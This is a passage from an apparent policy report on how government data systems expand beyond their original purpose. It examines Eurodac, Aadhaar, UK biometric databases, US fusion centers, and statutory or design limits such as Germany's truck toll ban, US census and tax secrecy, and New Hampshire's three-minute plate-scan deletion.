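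In 2009 the European Commission proposed letting police search the database too. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises EU institutions on privacy, objected. The proposal lapsed when a new EU treaty took effect, and the Commission left police access out of its 2010 draft to speed up agreement on the rest of the asylum law. In 2012 the Commission proposed police access again. The supervisor argued that the Commission had not shown why police needed asylum seekers' fingerprints, and that collecting data for one purpose did not justify using it for another.

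The European Parliament and the member states approved police access anyway, in Regulation 603/2013. From July 2015 police could search Eurodac in cases of terrorism or other serious crime, after trying other fingerprint databases. A separate authority in each country has to check that each request meets the conditions. Police access began almost six years after the Commission first proposed it, though the delay was due more to the treaty and the asylum negotiations than to the supervisor's advice.

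A further regulation, 2024/1358, has applied since June 2026. It adds facial images, lowers the minimum age from 14 to six and makes controlling irregular immigration one of the database's purposes. It also extends storage for people who cross the border irregularly from 18 months to five years. Lawmakers justified the lower age partly as a way to trace missing and trafficked children. In 2016 the supervisor had asked the Commission to base any collection of facial images on evidence that it was necessary and proportionate. The facial images remained in the law, which took eight years to pass, mainly because governments disagreed about the wider asylum package.

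The supervisor advised on every major expansion, but lawmakers were free to ignore the advice. The law set the original limit on use, and the institutions that wanted the new uses could change that law.

### Aadhaar

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that an Indian government authority links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government set up the authority by executive order in 2009, mainly to get welfare to the right people and stop duplicate claims. It presented enrolment as voluntary. In December 2011 a parliamentary committee rejected the bill that would have given the scheme a legal basis, but enrolment continued without that basis for more than four years.

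Officials meanwhile began to require the number for services. In 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking one, and in 2015 it confined Aadhaar to a short list of welfare schemes. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 then let the government require the number for many benefits, and Section 57 of the Act let companies use it to check a person's identity under any law or contract. By 2017 the government was requiring Indians to link their numbers to their tax records, bank accounts and mobile phones.

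In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the Act, including the welfare requirement, by four votes to one. It also upheld the link to tax records, but struck down the compulsory links to bank accounts and phones, along with the part of section 57 that let companies use the system. The majority feared that companies would exploit people's data commercially. The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole Act.

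Private use of Aadhaar returned within six months. After a bill stalled in the upper house, the government issued an ordinance in March 2019, and Parliament replaced it with an amending act in July. Banks and phone companies could again use Aadhaar to identify customers, if customers chose it over other forms of identification. Supporters could fairly say this choice answered the Court's objection to compulsion, but it did less to address the concern about commercial exploitation. The choice also means little if the alternative is slow or the clerk never mentions it.

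Rules issued in January 2025 went further by allowing private organisations to apply to use Aadhaar authentication for purposes such as "ease of living". A government department and the Aadhaar authority decide whether to approve each application. The ministry had invited public comments on a draft in 2023, but the final rules kept the draft's central change. "Ease of living" is at least as broad as the "public safety" purpose in San Diego's streetlight ordinance, so it would be hard to show that any particular service fell outside it.

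The limits on Aadhaar held better against the police. During an investigation into the rape of a child in Goa, a court ordered the Aadhaar authority to hand over fingerprints for comparison. The authority fought the order, and in March 2014 the Supreme Court blocked it and barred the authority from sharing anyone's biometric data without consent. The 2016 Act kept a ban on sharing fingerprints and iris scans, with an exception for national security. Here the database's operator wanted to keep the limit, which is rare among the systems examined so far.

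### The UK DNA database

The police DNA database for England and Wales began in 1995. At the time, police had to destroy DNA from people who were acquitted or never prosecuted, but they did not always do so. In 1998 a profile that police should have deleted after a burglary acquittal matched DNA from a rape, and in 2000 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that judges could admit such evidence. The next year Parliament removed the duty to destroy DNA. The new law also retroactively authorised police to keep profiles they should already have deleted. From 2004 police could take DNA from anyone they arrested for all but the most minor offences.

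Two people in Sheffield challenged the police's refusal to destroy their fingerprints and DNA. One, known as S., was 11 when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and was later acquitted. Prosecutors dropped a harassment case against the other, Michael Marper. British courts sided with the police, but in December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *S. and Marper* that this "blanket and indiscriminate" retention violated the right to private life.

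The ruling did not settle how long police could keep the data. The Labour government consulted the public in 2009 and passed a law that would have let police keep most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years. The coalition government that took office in 2010 dropped that plan and passed the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Police must now usually delete the profile of someone they arrest but do not charge. If they charge someone with a serious offence but the person is not convicted, they may keep the profile for three years, and a court can add two more. By the time these rules took effect in October 2013, the authorities had deleted about 1.77 million profiles of unconvicted people and children and destroyed about 7.75 million DNA samples.

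This is the largest reversal in any of the three databases. It needed a judgment from a court outside the country and a change of government, and it came nearly five years after the judgment. It has lasted, although one safeguard depends on a single official. Police can ask the Biometrics Commissioner for permission to keep the profile of someone arrested for a serious offence but not charged. In *Home Office Consultation*, his response to a government consultation in February 2026, the current commissioner, William Webster, reported a "considerable backlog" of these requests because the post had been vacant. He wants the law to let others decide requests when there is no commissioner.

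### Custody photographs

The 2012 Act did not cover the photographs police take of people they arrest. That same year, the High Court ruled that the way the London police kept photographs of unconvicted people was unlawful, but this time Parliament set no deletion schedule. After a government review in 2017, unconvicted people gained the right to ask for deletion, but they have to know they can ask, and police may refuse.

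Photographs of people who had been arrested used to be records that an officer looked up by name. Since 2014, a national tool has let police compare them with a face from CCTV or a phone. Police now run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office acknowledges in the paper that the rules on police photographs date from before computers could match faces quickly and accurately. As with Swedish telephone metadata, the type of data stayed the same while its uses grew.

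Police then put the search on officers' phones, so an officer can photograph someone stopped in the street and check the image against the custody photographs without arresting them. In December 2025 two forces were doing this. By 20 November 2026, 100 officers of London's Metropolitan Police were testing it, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026). Searching from officers' phones was the least popular use in a Home Office survey of 3,920 people, with 11% saying it was never acceptable, compared with 1% for searches of images from past crimes.

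### Passport photographs and a promise to consult

Passport applicants must supply a photograph, which the government keeps for 80 years. No statute sets that period. Ministers rely on the royal prerogative, inherited powers they can exercise without a vote in Parliament.

Police forces searched the passport database with facial recognition 391 times over five years, according to freedom of information data in Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*. Most of the searches took place in 2023, when more than two thirds of the regional forces in England, Wales and Scotland ran at least one. Police search custody photographs far more often, but each passport search compares one face with those of some 45 million passport holders, most of whom the police have never had reason to suspect.

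In a letter that the campaign group Privacy International posted online, the Home Office (2024) described these searches as few and limited to the most serious investigations. It added that going further would require "significant policy work and likely further consultation and scrutiny". This is close to a consultation pledge, though a weak one. The word "likely" allows the Home Office to expand the searches without consulting, the letter doesn't say who would be consulted, and the pledge covers only steps beyond a practice that the public had just learned about.

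The Home Office did later consult the public. In September 2025 it issued guidance on how its staff should handle police requests (Home Office, 2025), and in December it opened a consultation on a new law for facial recognition. At present, Home Office staff search passport and immigration photographs for the police, and only for serious crime, national security or the protection of life. The Home Office asked whether police should be able to search these databases themselves when their own records failed to identify someone. The searches could be for serious offences, to find missing or vulnerable people, or to identify people who were injured, unwell or dead. While the consultation was open, the policing minister told Parliament in *Passports* (Jones, 2026) that the government was not adding passport photographs to databases for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by.

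So the promise held for the police, at least on paper, but less clearly for the Home Office's own staff. In July 2026, after the consultation had closed but before the government had answered it, the Home Office (2026) issued guidance on searches that its immigration, border and passport officers request. A second version, issued on 28 August, allows requests connected with border security, customs revenue, immigration or nationality (Home Office, 2026). Officers may also request a search to find out whether someone "has obtained or sought anything to which the person is not legally entitled". That could cover conduct far less serious than the crimes for which police may request a search.

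The guidance is also inconsistent. One passage limits searches to serious crime, national security and the protection of life, but the next page gives the much wider list. A mid-ranking official can normally approve a request. Officers outside the Passport Office cannot search passport photographs directly, but some immigration teams can search immigration photographs themselves.

The guidance does not prove a new expansion, because these searches may have begun years before it was written. They also did not clearly break the 2024 promise, which concerned police access and gave the public no say over another group of users in the same ministry.

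### What the 2026 consultation changed

Webster asked for a law under which any unlisted use of these technologies would be an offence until Parliament had debated and approved it. He also wanted an independent regulator to authorise high-risk uses in advance, strict control over data that other services had collected for other purposes, and a clear legal basis for keeping custody photographs. The legal reform group JUSTICE (2026) also wanted the law to regulate tools by their use, whatever the technology. Under such a rule, a new search feature would count as a new use even if it ran on old photographs.

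The consultation drew 1,261 online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The government responded on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), promising a statute and an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. The original proposal covered only law enforcement organisations, which Webster had argued was far too narrow. The new plan also covers other public bodies, with a separate code for businesses.

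In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the response but said it left open who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money. The answers depend on a Police Reform Bill that the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote.

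Use of live facial recognition grew while the government was deciding how to regulate it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the government spent £11 million to triple the number of vans with the technology. Under the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, immigration officers had planned to use live cameras at ports to look for people who had returned despite a deportation order or were wanted for immigration crimes. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Home Office documents described using live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which need not involve a crime.

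The government broke no promise to wait, because it had not made one. It consulted on rules for a technology that police were already using and could keep using in the meantime. The Scottish government, by contrast, intends to make sure that police use of facial recognition is lawful before deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). If it does, Scottish lawmakers will decide before police have equipment they want to keep and arrests they can cite to justify it.

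### Results on the outcome scale

| Expansion | Who authorised it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eurodac: police searches, 2015 | EU lawmakers | Delayed |
| Eurodac: facial images and children from age six, 2026 | EU lawmakers | Delayed, mostly by other disputes |
| Aadhaar: fingerprints for a police investigation, 2014 | A court in Goa | Prevented |
| Aadhaar: compulsory link to phones and bank accounts, 2017 | The government | Reversed later, in 2018 |
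| Aadhaar: use by companies, 2016 | Parliament | Reversed in 2018, then restored in narrower form from 2019 |
| UK DNA: profiles of unconvicted people, 2001 | Parliament | Reversed later, by 2013 |
| UK custody photographs: face searches, 2014 | Police and Home Office, with no specific statute | Not restrained |
| UK passport photographs: searches for police | Home Office, under the prerogative | Narrowed to serious cases so far |
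| UK passport photographs: searches for Home Office staff | Home Office, under the prerogative | Not restrained |

### Is it function creep if a legislature votes for it?

Defenders of these expansions can argue that many were democratic decisions. EU lawmakers published their plans for Eurodac, heard the supervisor's objections and voted. A parliament that sets up a database for one purpose in 2000 has no right to bind the voters of 2024, who may care more about crime or border control. On Koops's strict definition, an expansion that lawmakers openly acknowledged and debated isn't function creep.

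Public opinion gives the objection some support. The Home Office cites a survey by the UK's data protection regulator in which 68% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching passport photographs. There is also a legal argument for it. In his 2021 *Response to the Government's Statutory Consultation on the Surveillance Camera Code*, Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, pointed out that the state has a duty to protect people from serious violence, and that police must use the means reasonably available to them.

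If creep means change that nobody has openly decided on, the objection succeeds for Eurodac's police access. It is weaker where lawmakers ratified what officials had already done. British police kept DNA profiles unlawfully before Parliament allowed it, and Aadhaar had enrolled hundreds of millions of people before it had a statute. Lawmakers held a real vote in both cases, but refusing would have meant dismantling part of a working system, which is much harder than declining to build it.

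A vote also does little to protect people who have no part in it. Asylum seekers and six-year-olds cannot vote for the lawmakers who opened their fingerprints to the police. Sampson wrote that the law on keeping and using biometrics had been "almost entirely the product of litigation". Elected lawmakers expanded the DNA database, for example, and judges made them cut it back.

Even where the objection succeeds and democratic approval makes the later use legitimate, that approval doesn't show that the original limit held or that people could rely on it. An asylum seeker who gave fingerprints in 2005 did so under a law that reserved Eurodac for asylum claims, and lawmakers later changed that law to allow other uses.

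Authorisation makes an expansion easier to challenge. S. and Marper could challenge a published rule that applied to everyone in their position, and the Indian Supreme Court could strike out a particular section of an Act. While police searched passport photographs without announcing it, passport holders had no such rule to challenge, and they learned the number of searches only because journalists asked for it. Parliament may yet authorise future searches in the Police Reform Bill, but police had already run the first 391 without a democratic decision.

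## What do fusion centers show about privacy rules that the operator enforces itself?

American fusion centers are state and regional offices where local, state and federal agencies pool information. Unlike the British police who searched passport photographs with few published rules, the centers have had a detailed rule from the start. A federal regulation bars them from keeping intelligence files on anyone not reasonably suspected of a crime. But the centers mostly enforce it themselves, and the federal officials above them have often wanted more sharing. The regulation did little to stop centers from reporting on peaceful protests or passing information to immigration investigators.

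### How a fusion center works

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University that wants tighter oversight, counted 80 fusion centers in *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022). State and local governments run the centers and staff them mostly with their own police, who work alongside people from public health and emergency agencies, the National Guard, private companies, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

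Everyone who joins a center brings access to their home agency's databases. Staff can also search national systems. One, run by the FBI, reportedly held more than 180 million records by 2015, including some on witnesses. Another includes parking tickets and license plate sightings. Many centers buy personal data from commercial brokers. Police and the public send in suspicious activity reports, which describe behaviour that might be linked to terrorism or other crime.

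Analysts turn this material into bulletins for police, forward suspicious activity reports to federal systems and answer other agencies' questions. Database audits miss some of this sharing because it often happens by email, by phone or in person.

Suppose a city detective at a fusion center asks the federal agent at the next desk to look someone up, and the agent finds a record that a third agency created. The detective answers to a police chief, the agent answers to a department in Washington, and the third agency doesn't know about the conversation. No single statute created the network of fusion centers or defined its mission, and the Brennan Center found that no federal body accepts responsibility for overseeing it. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that police can "policy shop" between state and federal regulation for the most permissive privacy rules.

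### From terrorism to all crimes and all hazards

Most fusion centers opened in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to help agencies predict and prevent terrorism. Some local agencies doubted that the terrorist threat in their area justified taking part, so centers widened their purpose to "all crimes" to attract them. Centers later widened it again to "all hazards" as they recruited companies and agencies outside law enforcement. In a 2017 DHS survey, 94% of centers named counterterrorism among their top five priorities, but only 16% of their analysts specialised in it.

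No written rule prevented fusion centers from expanding their purpose. The federal privacy regulation had always covered ordinary crimes such as loan sharking and drug trafficking. It restricted whom a center could keep files on but let the center choose its purpose.

### The written safeguards

The Justice Department issued that regulation, known as 28 CFR Part 23, in 1980, after police intelligence units had spied on unions, protest movements and political opponents. It applies to shared criminal intelligence systems that receive money under a 1968 crime control law. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2009) sets these main limits:

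- A system may keep intelligence on a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime, meaning enough facts for a trained officer to see a "reasonable possibility" of it.
- It may not keep information on political, religious or social views unless the information directly relates to crime and the subject meets the same test.
- It may share intelligence only with people who need it for law enforcement.
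- It must review each record within five years and confirm that the record still qualifies.

Part 23 also requires the operator to get the federal funder's approval before making major changes to a system's design, and to notify the funder before starting formal exchanges with systems that the grant documents did not list. But the funder is part of a federal government that set out to increase sharing, and neither requirement covers using a system for a new purpose.

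The center that operates the system is the first to enforce its rules. It must establish reasonable suspicion, but it may delegate that judgement to the agency that supplied the information if it can inspect that agency's files. The Attorney General may waive any requirement after a convincing showing that the waiver would improve intelligence sharing without violating anyone's rights.

Federal grant conditions call for a written privacy policy, and fusion centers appoint privacy officers, usually from their own staff. DHS audits the centers every year. According to the Brennan Center, these audits rely on what centers report about themselves and check whether policies are in place rather than whether intelligence reports comply with them.

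### How officials got around the suspicion test

The Justice Department loosened the test before the centers existed. *Criminal Intelligence Sharing Systems; Policy Clarification* (Bureau of Justice Assistance, 1999) allowed systems to record people who did not meet the test if their details helped identify a suspect or were relevant to the suspect's crimes. A file on a suspected drug dealer could therefore name a relative whom nobody suspected.

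After 2001 the test became an obstacle to collecting tips about terrorism. In July 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs (2008) proposed amending Part 23. According to the Brennan Center, the attempt failed after civil rights groups and even associations of police intelligence officials opposed it. Several police agencies and fusion center leaders also balked at joining a national programme for suspicious activity reports, because its standard was lower than those in Part 23 or their own policies.

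To win them over, the programme's manager required reports to be "reasonably indicative" of crime associated with terrorism, which sounded much like the old test. Justice Department officials then quietly told police to read the phrase more permissively. The operators had defended their own limit, as India's Aadhaar authority did when a court demanded fingerprints. But officials above them got most of what the failed amendment would have allowed, without making another public proposal that anyone could oppose.

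Agencies submitted about 100,000 suspicious activity reports between 2010 and 2017. Only 2.3% furthered an FBI investigation or involved someone on the terrorist watch list. Most tips in ordinary police work don't help an investigation either, but a strict suspicion test would have kept many of these reports out of shared systems.

### What investigators and leaked documents found

In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a two-year inquiry. Its staff reviewed more than 80,000 pages of documents, surveyed fusion centers nationwide and interviewed dozens of officials. They also examined more than 600 reports spanning about a year, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. One of those reports concerned a Muslim community group's list of recommended books.

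The subcommittee called the intelligence "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely" and usually unrelated to terrorism. It found no clear example of a center's intelligence helping to disrupt a terrorist plot. DHS could not establish how much it had spent, and estimates ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion.

One safeguard partly worked. Reviewers at DHS headquarters, outside the centers, had blocked nearly a third of the reports before publication, some over civil liberties concerns. But by the time they saw a report, an officer had already gathered the information.

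According to Common Dreams (2013), a 2013 Brennan Center study of 19 fusion centers, 16 police departments and 14 terrorism task forces described the wider system as "organized chaos", with inconsistent local standards and too little oversight.

In 2020 hackers took 269 gigabytes of files from a fusion center contractor, covering 24 years and coming from 251 police agencies as well as federal bodies. The leak, known as BlueLeaks, and other reporting showed how centers had monitored that summer's protests over police killings. Austin's center searched social media for events hosted by Black Lives Matter organisers. It wrote reports on a meditation circle and candlelight vigils, and shared them with agencies including the CIA and ICE. Northern California's center sent warnings about rallies to some 14,000 officers without citing any specific threat. Maine's center passed on a federal alert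 about piles of bricks supposedly left for rioters, a claim that came from a far-right social media account.

Some protests did involve violence, and police have good reason to know where crowds will gather. A center can therefore describe a bulletin as event planning rather than intelligence about anyone's politics. Boston's center says it reports on constitutionally protected activity only "for operational planning" (French, 2025, *Bid to Renew Federal Grant Sparks Concern Boston May Help Trump’s DHS*). Part 23's limit on political files has little force if the office that writes the bulletin also chooses its label. Privacy officers may have stopped other bulletins, but a leak of finished documents would reveal little about those.

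### The centers' defence

DHS said the Senate report was outdated and inaccurate and overlooked the benefits for local governments. The full Senate committee also denounced its own subcommittee's work and credited the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", according to Dansky (2012), of the ACLU. DHS officials had said the centers helped uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). Both sides could be partly right, because a center can help with an investigation without supplying the intelligence that disrupted the plot.

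Fusion centers' claims about ordinary crime are hard to check. One center said it had helped arrest a man who threatened to shoot up a shopping mall, but San Jose police publicly contradicted this. The center's director later acknowledged that it is difficult to connect a particular report to an arrest.

The strongest evidence in the centers' favor may come from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They reportedly alerted federal agencies to posts by far-right militants preparing for violence, and the leaders of the FBI and DHS ignored the warnings. Michael German, a former FBI agent who co-wrote the Brennan Center's 2022 study, argued in PBS's *Intelligence fusion centers under scrutiny, accused of undermining civil rights* that the network's constant alarms weaken the response to real threats. The study says it is unclear whether that is why officials ignored the warnings about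 the Capitol.

DHS's civil liberties office recommended in 2013 that fusion centers adopt policies comparable to Part 23. Nine years later, the Brennan Center concluded that DHS had made few efforts to carry out the Senate's recommendations.

### Legislators and the budget

Since centers now get most of their money from states and cities, local legislators can threaten to withhold it. In 2021 Maine's House of Representatives passed a bill to end funding for the state's center, but the Senate rejected it.

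Boston's council went further, repeatedly refusing state money over two years for the Boston Regional Intelligence Center, which manages the police department's gang database. In 2021 more than 97% of the people in the database were Black or Latino. In 2022 a federal appeals court criticised the database's "erratic points system", which had contributed to an immigrant being wrongly identified as a gang member.

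In 2023 the Boston City Council voted seven to five to accept $3.4 million in police grants, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Boston City Council approves controversy plagued police grants*. Mayor Michelle Wu, who had voted against the money as a councillor, said new rules had led the police to remove almost 2,500 names since 2021. Her administration also agreed to two hearings a year on the center.

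The refusals probably gave the council more leverage, but the police were also under pressure from the court ruling and a state investigation. The center had other sources of money, including a large federal grant. Universal Hub reported that when the center later stood to receive $2.5 million from another federal grant, a minority of councillors tried to delay the vote for more hearings and lost.

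### Immigration enforcement

Fusion centers gave ICE indirect access to local data long before 2025. In March 2018, an ICE employee who could search only commercial databases asked a contact to run a license plate and received a report, according to emails quoted by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. The group argued in *S.T.O.P. Report Details Local Police Deportation Data Partnerships with ICE* (2024) that the centers let ICE get around sanctuary laws, which limit local help with deportations.

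Boston has had such a law, the Trust Act, since 2014. It bars police from helping with civil immigration enforcement but lets them share information with Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's investigative branch, for other purposes. In 2015 Boston school police wrongly labelled a Salvadoran teenager a gang associate after a cafeteria argument and sent their report to the center. HSI obtained the report, and an immigration judge relied on the resulting evidence to deport him.

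In March 2025 the center's director told the council that the center shared information with the investigative branch but not with the branch that carries out deportations. Kade Crockford of the ACLU replied that the investigators, the FBI and other federal agencies were now all working on civil immigration cases. If so, Boston's information can be used for deportations even though no policy in Boston has changed.

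In August 2025 DHS also changed the terms of the grant that supports the center, requiring recipients to spend 10% of it on "border crisis response and enforcement". State agencies applying for the grant must coordinate with ICE on projects within that share. Wu argued that Boston's existing harbour security work met the requirement and that city and state law ruled out anything more.

The council has struggled to find out what the police share. Two councillors asked in August 2025 for the city's agreements with federal agencies and had no reply six months later, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *City councillors press BPD on collaboration with feds*. The police had also admitted to repeatedly using social media surveillance technology without giving the council the advance notice that city law requires.

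Wu announced new limits on ICE in early 2026, including a ban on staging operations on city property. Activists objected that the limits left the center's information sharing in place, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Activists worried that city, fed officials are too close for comfort* (2026). Eleven councillors put their names to Boston City Council's *Order for a Hearing on the Civil Rights, Constitutional, and Legal Implications* (2026), which covers the center, license plate readers and federal task forces.

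It is unclear how many deportations have begun with fusion center data, but the number of people who could use it for that purpose is growing. *Force Multiplied* (Silveira and Rose, 2026) estimates that ICE has deputised more than 29,000 state and local officers, double the figure in February. An officer with ordinary access to a center's information may now also have immigration powers.

### Results on the outcome scale

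| Expansion | Rule or check in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From terrorism to all crimes and all hazards | No limit on purpose | Not restrained |
| Suspicious activity reports below Part 23's standard | The programme's "reasonably indicative" test, which officials told police to read permissively | Not restrained |
| Monitoring of peaceful protest, 2020 | Part 23 and the centers' own policies | Not restrained |
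| Boston: gang database | Council funding votes, a court ruling and police rules | Narrowed |
| Boston: information for immigration enforcement | Trust Act, which police apply themselves | Narrowed on paper; actual effect unclear |

### Whom to consult when nobody owns the decision

A pledge to consult depends on somebody deciding to expand a system and being able to wait while others respond. At a fusion center, expansion can result from several small decisions by different agencies. In the Boston teenager's case, school police wrote a report, the center received it and federal investigators used it. Each agency could have promised to consult before expanding its own work and still seen no reason to consult.

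Shared control also limits the consulted party. Boston's council can question the city's police and refuse grants, but it cannot stop DHS from giving its own investigators new duties. In the model of a pledge set out earlier, shared control makes it less likely that anyone will recognise an expansion or that an objection will bind everyone involved.

Part 23 already requires some of this. One senior official must accept responsibility for a joint system in writing, and every participating agency must accept the system's rules in writing. A stronger version could require that official to consult a named outside body before the center adds a partner, a type of data or a purpose. Partners would also have to agree that limits on the data still apply after they receive it, even when their own duties change.

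Someone outside the centers would need to check compliance. The Brennan Center wants Congress to appoint a special inspector general to audit the network, followed by a permanent independent oversight body. Urgent warnings could be exempt from consultation, since officials could object that it would delay them. Part 23 already lets centers share an assessment beyond law enforcement when necessary to avoid imminent danger to life or property.

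## Which kinds of commitment have held?

Limits on data systems have held best where no central store existed, where the operator had to erase data within minutes, or where a statute overrode every other law police might have used to get the data. German police still can't use the country's truck toll records, more than twenty years after the toll began. Other statutory limits have not held. Congress suspended US census confidentiality in 1942, and in 2025 the American tax agency gave immigration authorities about 47,000 addresses before a judge stopped the sharing.

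Fusion centers mostly oversee themselves. The designs below depend less on the operator's goodwill, and each has faced pressure from people who wanted to use the data for other purposes.

### The German truck toll

In 2005, Germany began charging heavy trucks for each kilometre they drove on motorways. On-board units record each truck's position, and roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles to catch drivers who haven't paid. Police could use such records to find a stolen truck or to work out who had been near a murder scene.

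The original bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, allowed the data to be used only for collecting the toll and checking payment. But in 2003, before the toll had started, a court in Gummersbach relied on general criminal procedure law to order the operator, Toll Collect, to give investigators data on a stolen truck. Parliament then added a sentence, which the Bundestag's research service quoted in 2005, forbidding anyone to pass on, use or seize the data under any other law. Without such a sentence, a rule that data serve "only" one purpose does not settle whether police can seize the data under another law that covers evidence of any kind.

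Several serious crimes have tested the ban. *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, by the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union, protested against a bill to lift it that an interior minister was drafting. It pointed out that the Bundestag had approved the toll only on condition that the data was not passed to others. A few years later, a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways, and federal police had to catch him without toll data. In 2017, Austrian toll records helped identify a truck driver who had murdered a jogger near Freiburg, and German justice ministers reconsidered the ban. *Mautdaten*, a page by German liberals who opposed the change, quotes a warning from that debate against rushing a change that affects basic rights.

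The truck toll has expanded greatly and Parliament has amended the toll law repeatedly, but police have not gained the access to toll data that they wanted. A 2021 bill in the Bundestag dealt with using the data for statistics and as evidence in cases about unpaid tolls. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), a federal government bill, prepared for drivers to pay through a phone app and gave the toll authority more data for its checks. None of its amendments opened the data to police. The Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), the federal law gazette, published the law on 1 December 2025. By then the toll had spread to all federal highways, and the weight threshold for trucks had fallen from 12 tonnes to 3.5.

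The ban has drawbacks, and detectives' complaints about it have some merit. It also didn't stop police from monitoring the motorways. To catch the gunman, they installed their own plate readers, which recorded drivers who had never used the toll system.

### Census answers in wartime

American census law forbids officials to reveal what a person wrote on the form or to use it for anything except statistics. In March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the government share census information with any agency for use in the war. In 2007 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer published evidence that in 1943 the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, a release that the 1942 act had made legal.

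The Bureau did more damage with data that the secrecy rule had never covered. It supplied counts of Japanese Americans, down to the city block, to the army officers planning to remove them from the West Coast. The rule allowed this because the counts didn't include names, but an officer who knew how many Japanese Americans lived on a block could find them without their census forms.

The suspension ended in 1947, and the rule has since become stronger. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that federal investigators could demand the copies of census forms that companies kept. Congress made those copies confidential the following year. In 1980 FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a search warrant, and the staff held them off until senior officials settled the matter without releasing any confidential forms. The Census Bureau has its own reason to resist, since people may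 not answer if they expect the police to read their forms.

### Tax records and deportation

Congress wrote the modern tax secrecy rule in 1976, after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must keep tax information confidential unless a listed exception applies. One exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The agency requesting the information must supply the taxpayer's name and address, and only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive it.

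In 2025 the IRS agreed to help ICE under this exception. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains how the exchange worked:

1. ICE sent a file on about 1.28 million people, with fields for name, social security number and address.
2. For most of the people it matched, the IRS compared the name and number with its own records.
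3. If they agreed, it returned the person's last known address. It didn't check the address ICE had supplied, as long as the field contained five or nine digits that could pass for a postal code.

Some of the address fields read "Unknown Address". The IRS released 47,289 addresses, and a single ICE employee received all of them. The requirement to supply an address makes an agency show that it already knows something about the person it is looking for. Once any five digits satisfied that requirement, ICE could use the tax system to find people it had lost track of.

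A nonprofit that advises low-income taxpayers, an association of small businesses and two unions sued, and a judge halted the data-sharing policy on 21 November 2025 (*Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The following February, an IRS official disclosed in a declaration how the matching had worked, and the judge then found that the agency had broken the secrecy law "approximately 42,695 times" (Fortune, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the injunction on 8 September 2026. When the government complained that the order hindered law enforcement, the court replied that this was "a gripe with Congress" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

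The law protected taxpayers less than this suggests. In February 2026 the same appeals court had ruled in a separate case that the agreement itself was probably lawful. It read the exception as letting the IRS release an address in response to any proper request, even if ICE wants only the address. The plaintiffs had argued that Congress never meant the exception to be used for finding people on a mass scale, but the court found no such limit in the text. The statute therefore blocked a careless procedure, but it may not block one in which ICE supplies a real address and names an investigator for each person.

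The remedy also came late. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) quotes the judges' view that unlawful disclosures would be "difficult or impossible to remedy". They therefore upheld an order requiring the IRS to give advance notice of further disclosures. The order requires only notice, but a judge can enforce it. They also warned officials of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful breaches. In February 2026 a court in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. The government appealed, and its brief relied on the earlier ruling that the agreement was probably lawful, according to Thomson Reuters. At the October hearing, First Circuit judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data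 Sharing*.

### Erasing plate scans in New Hampshire

All three secrecy laws protect data that still exist, so a later legislature or a careless official can open the files. New Hampshire instead chose to keep almost no license plate data. Its police have been allowed to use plate readers since 2016, but they must permanently destroy each scan within three minutes unless it leads to an arrest or citation or matches a car they are looking for.

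An invented example shows how much this removes. Suppose a town's cameras record 20,000 cars a day, spread evenly.

| Storage period | Sightings that police can search at any moment |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 600,000 |
| 7 days | 140,000 |
| 3 minutes | about 42 |

Nobody can work out where a driver sleeps from 42 sightings. A deputy in another state who searches on ICE's behalf finds nothing, whatever reason they enter.

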